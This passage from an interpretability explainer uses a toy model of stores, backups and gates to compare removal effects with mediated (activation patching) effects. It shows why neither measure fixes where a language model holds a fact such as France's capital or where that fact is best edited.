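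| Component tested | Total effect of the subject | Removal effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two stores that add up | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| A store with a silent backup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A constant push towards "Paris", alongside one store | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A gate after one store | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a silent backup, removing the store changes nothing, even though the intact model's answer came entirely from it. Removing the constant push lowers the logit by 4, but the push is the same whether or not the prompt names France, so it carries none of the effect of naming France. Yavuz's 12 neurons behaved much like the constant push in the capital questions. The effect of removing a component therefore can't be calculated from how much of the named country's effect it carries, or vice versa.

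A removal effect, with good controls, shows that the answer depends on leaving the subnetwork in place, but the subnetwork may carry no information about France. A mediated effect shows that the subnetwork can carry enough information about France to change the answer. However, that test puts the subnetwork's activations into a run where the other components have no information about the subject, so the intact model might reach the same answer another way.

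To connect the mediated effect with normal use, an experimenter can also work in the other direction, replacing the subnetwork's activations in the original run with those from the placeholder run:

$$M'_S = Y(x) - Y(x;\ S \leftarrow S(x'))$$

Large values of both *M* and *M*′ are good evidence that the intact model answers this prompt through the subnetwork. A small *M*′ is harder to interpret because a backup can hide the loss here too, as in the design with a silent backup, where *M*′ is 0.

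A large mediated effect does not show that a subnetwork is unique, either. With one store and one gate, each carries the whole effect of 4, so their shares add up to 200%. The complete residual stream after any layer also carries the whole effect. The result is informative about location only if the subnetwork is small and the experimenter has looked for alternatives. It also does not show where the fact is stored, because the gate has the same removal and mediated effects as a single store would.

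Bayazit and colleagues measured removal effects only. Elhelo and colleagues also copied activations into a placeholder run, so they have evidence of mediation for their format-specific subnetworks. Masks over individual weights have no activations of their own to copy, but an experimenter could split a layer's output into two parts:

$$Wh = \big((1-m)\odot W\big)h + (m \odot W)h$$

Here *W* is a weight matrix, *h* is its input, and *m* marks the weights in the subnetwork. The last term is the subnetwork's contribution. Copying that term from the run on one prompt into the run on another would test whether the weights a mask removes carry information about the subject of the question.

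### Where an edit works

Finding where a fact's effect passes through a model also does not show where to edit the fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared activation patching results with the success of edits at different layers, and found that patching poorly predicted which layers were best to edit.

The toy model shows why this can happen. Suppose an editor wants the model to answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of France. The editor could place a new component after the gate that adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" on that question. The edit would succeed, although the new component is far from the store and had no part in the original answer. The store would still add 4 to the logit of "Paris", so undoing the edit would restore the old answer.
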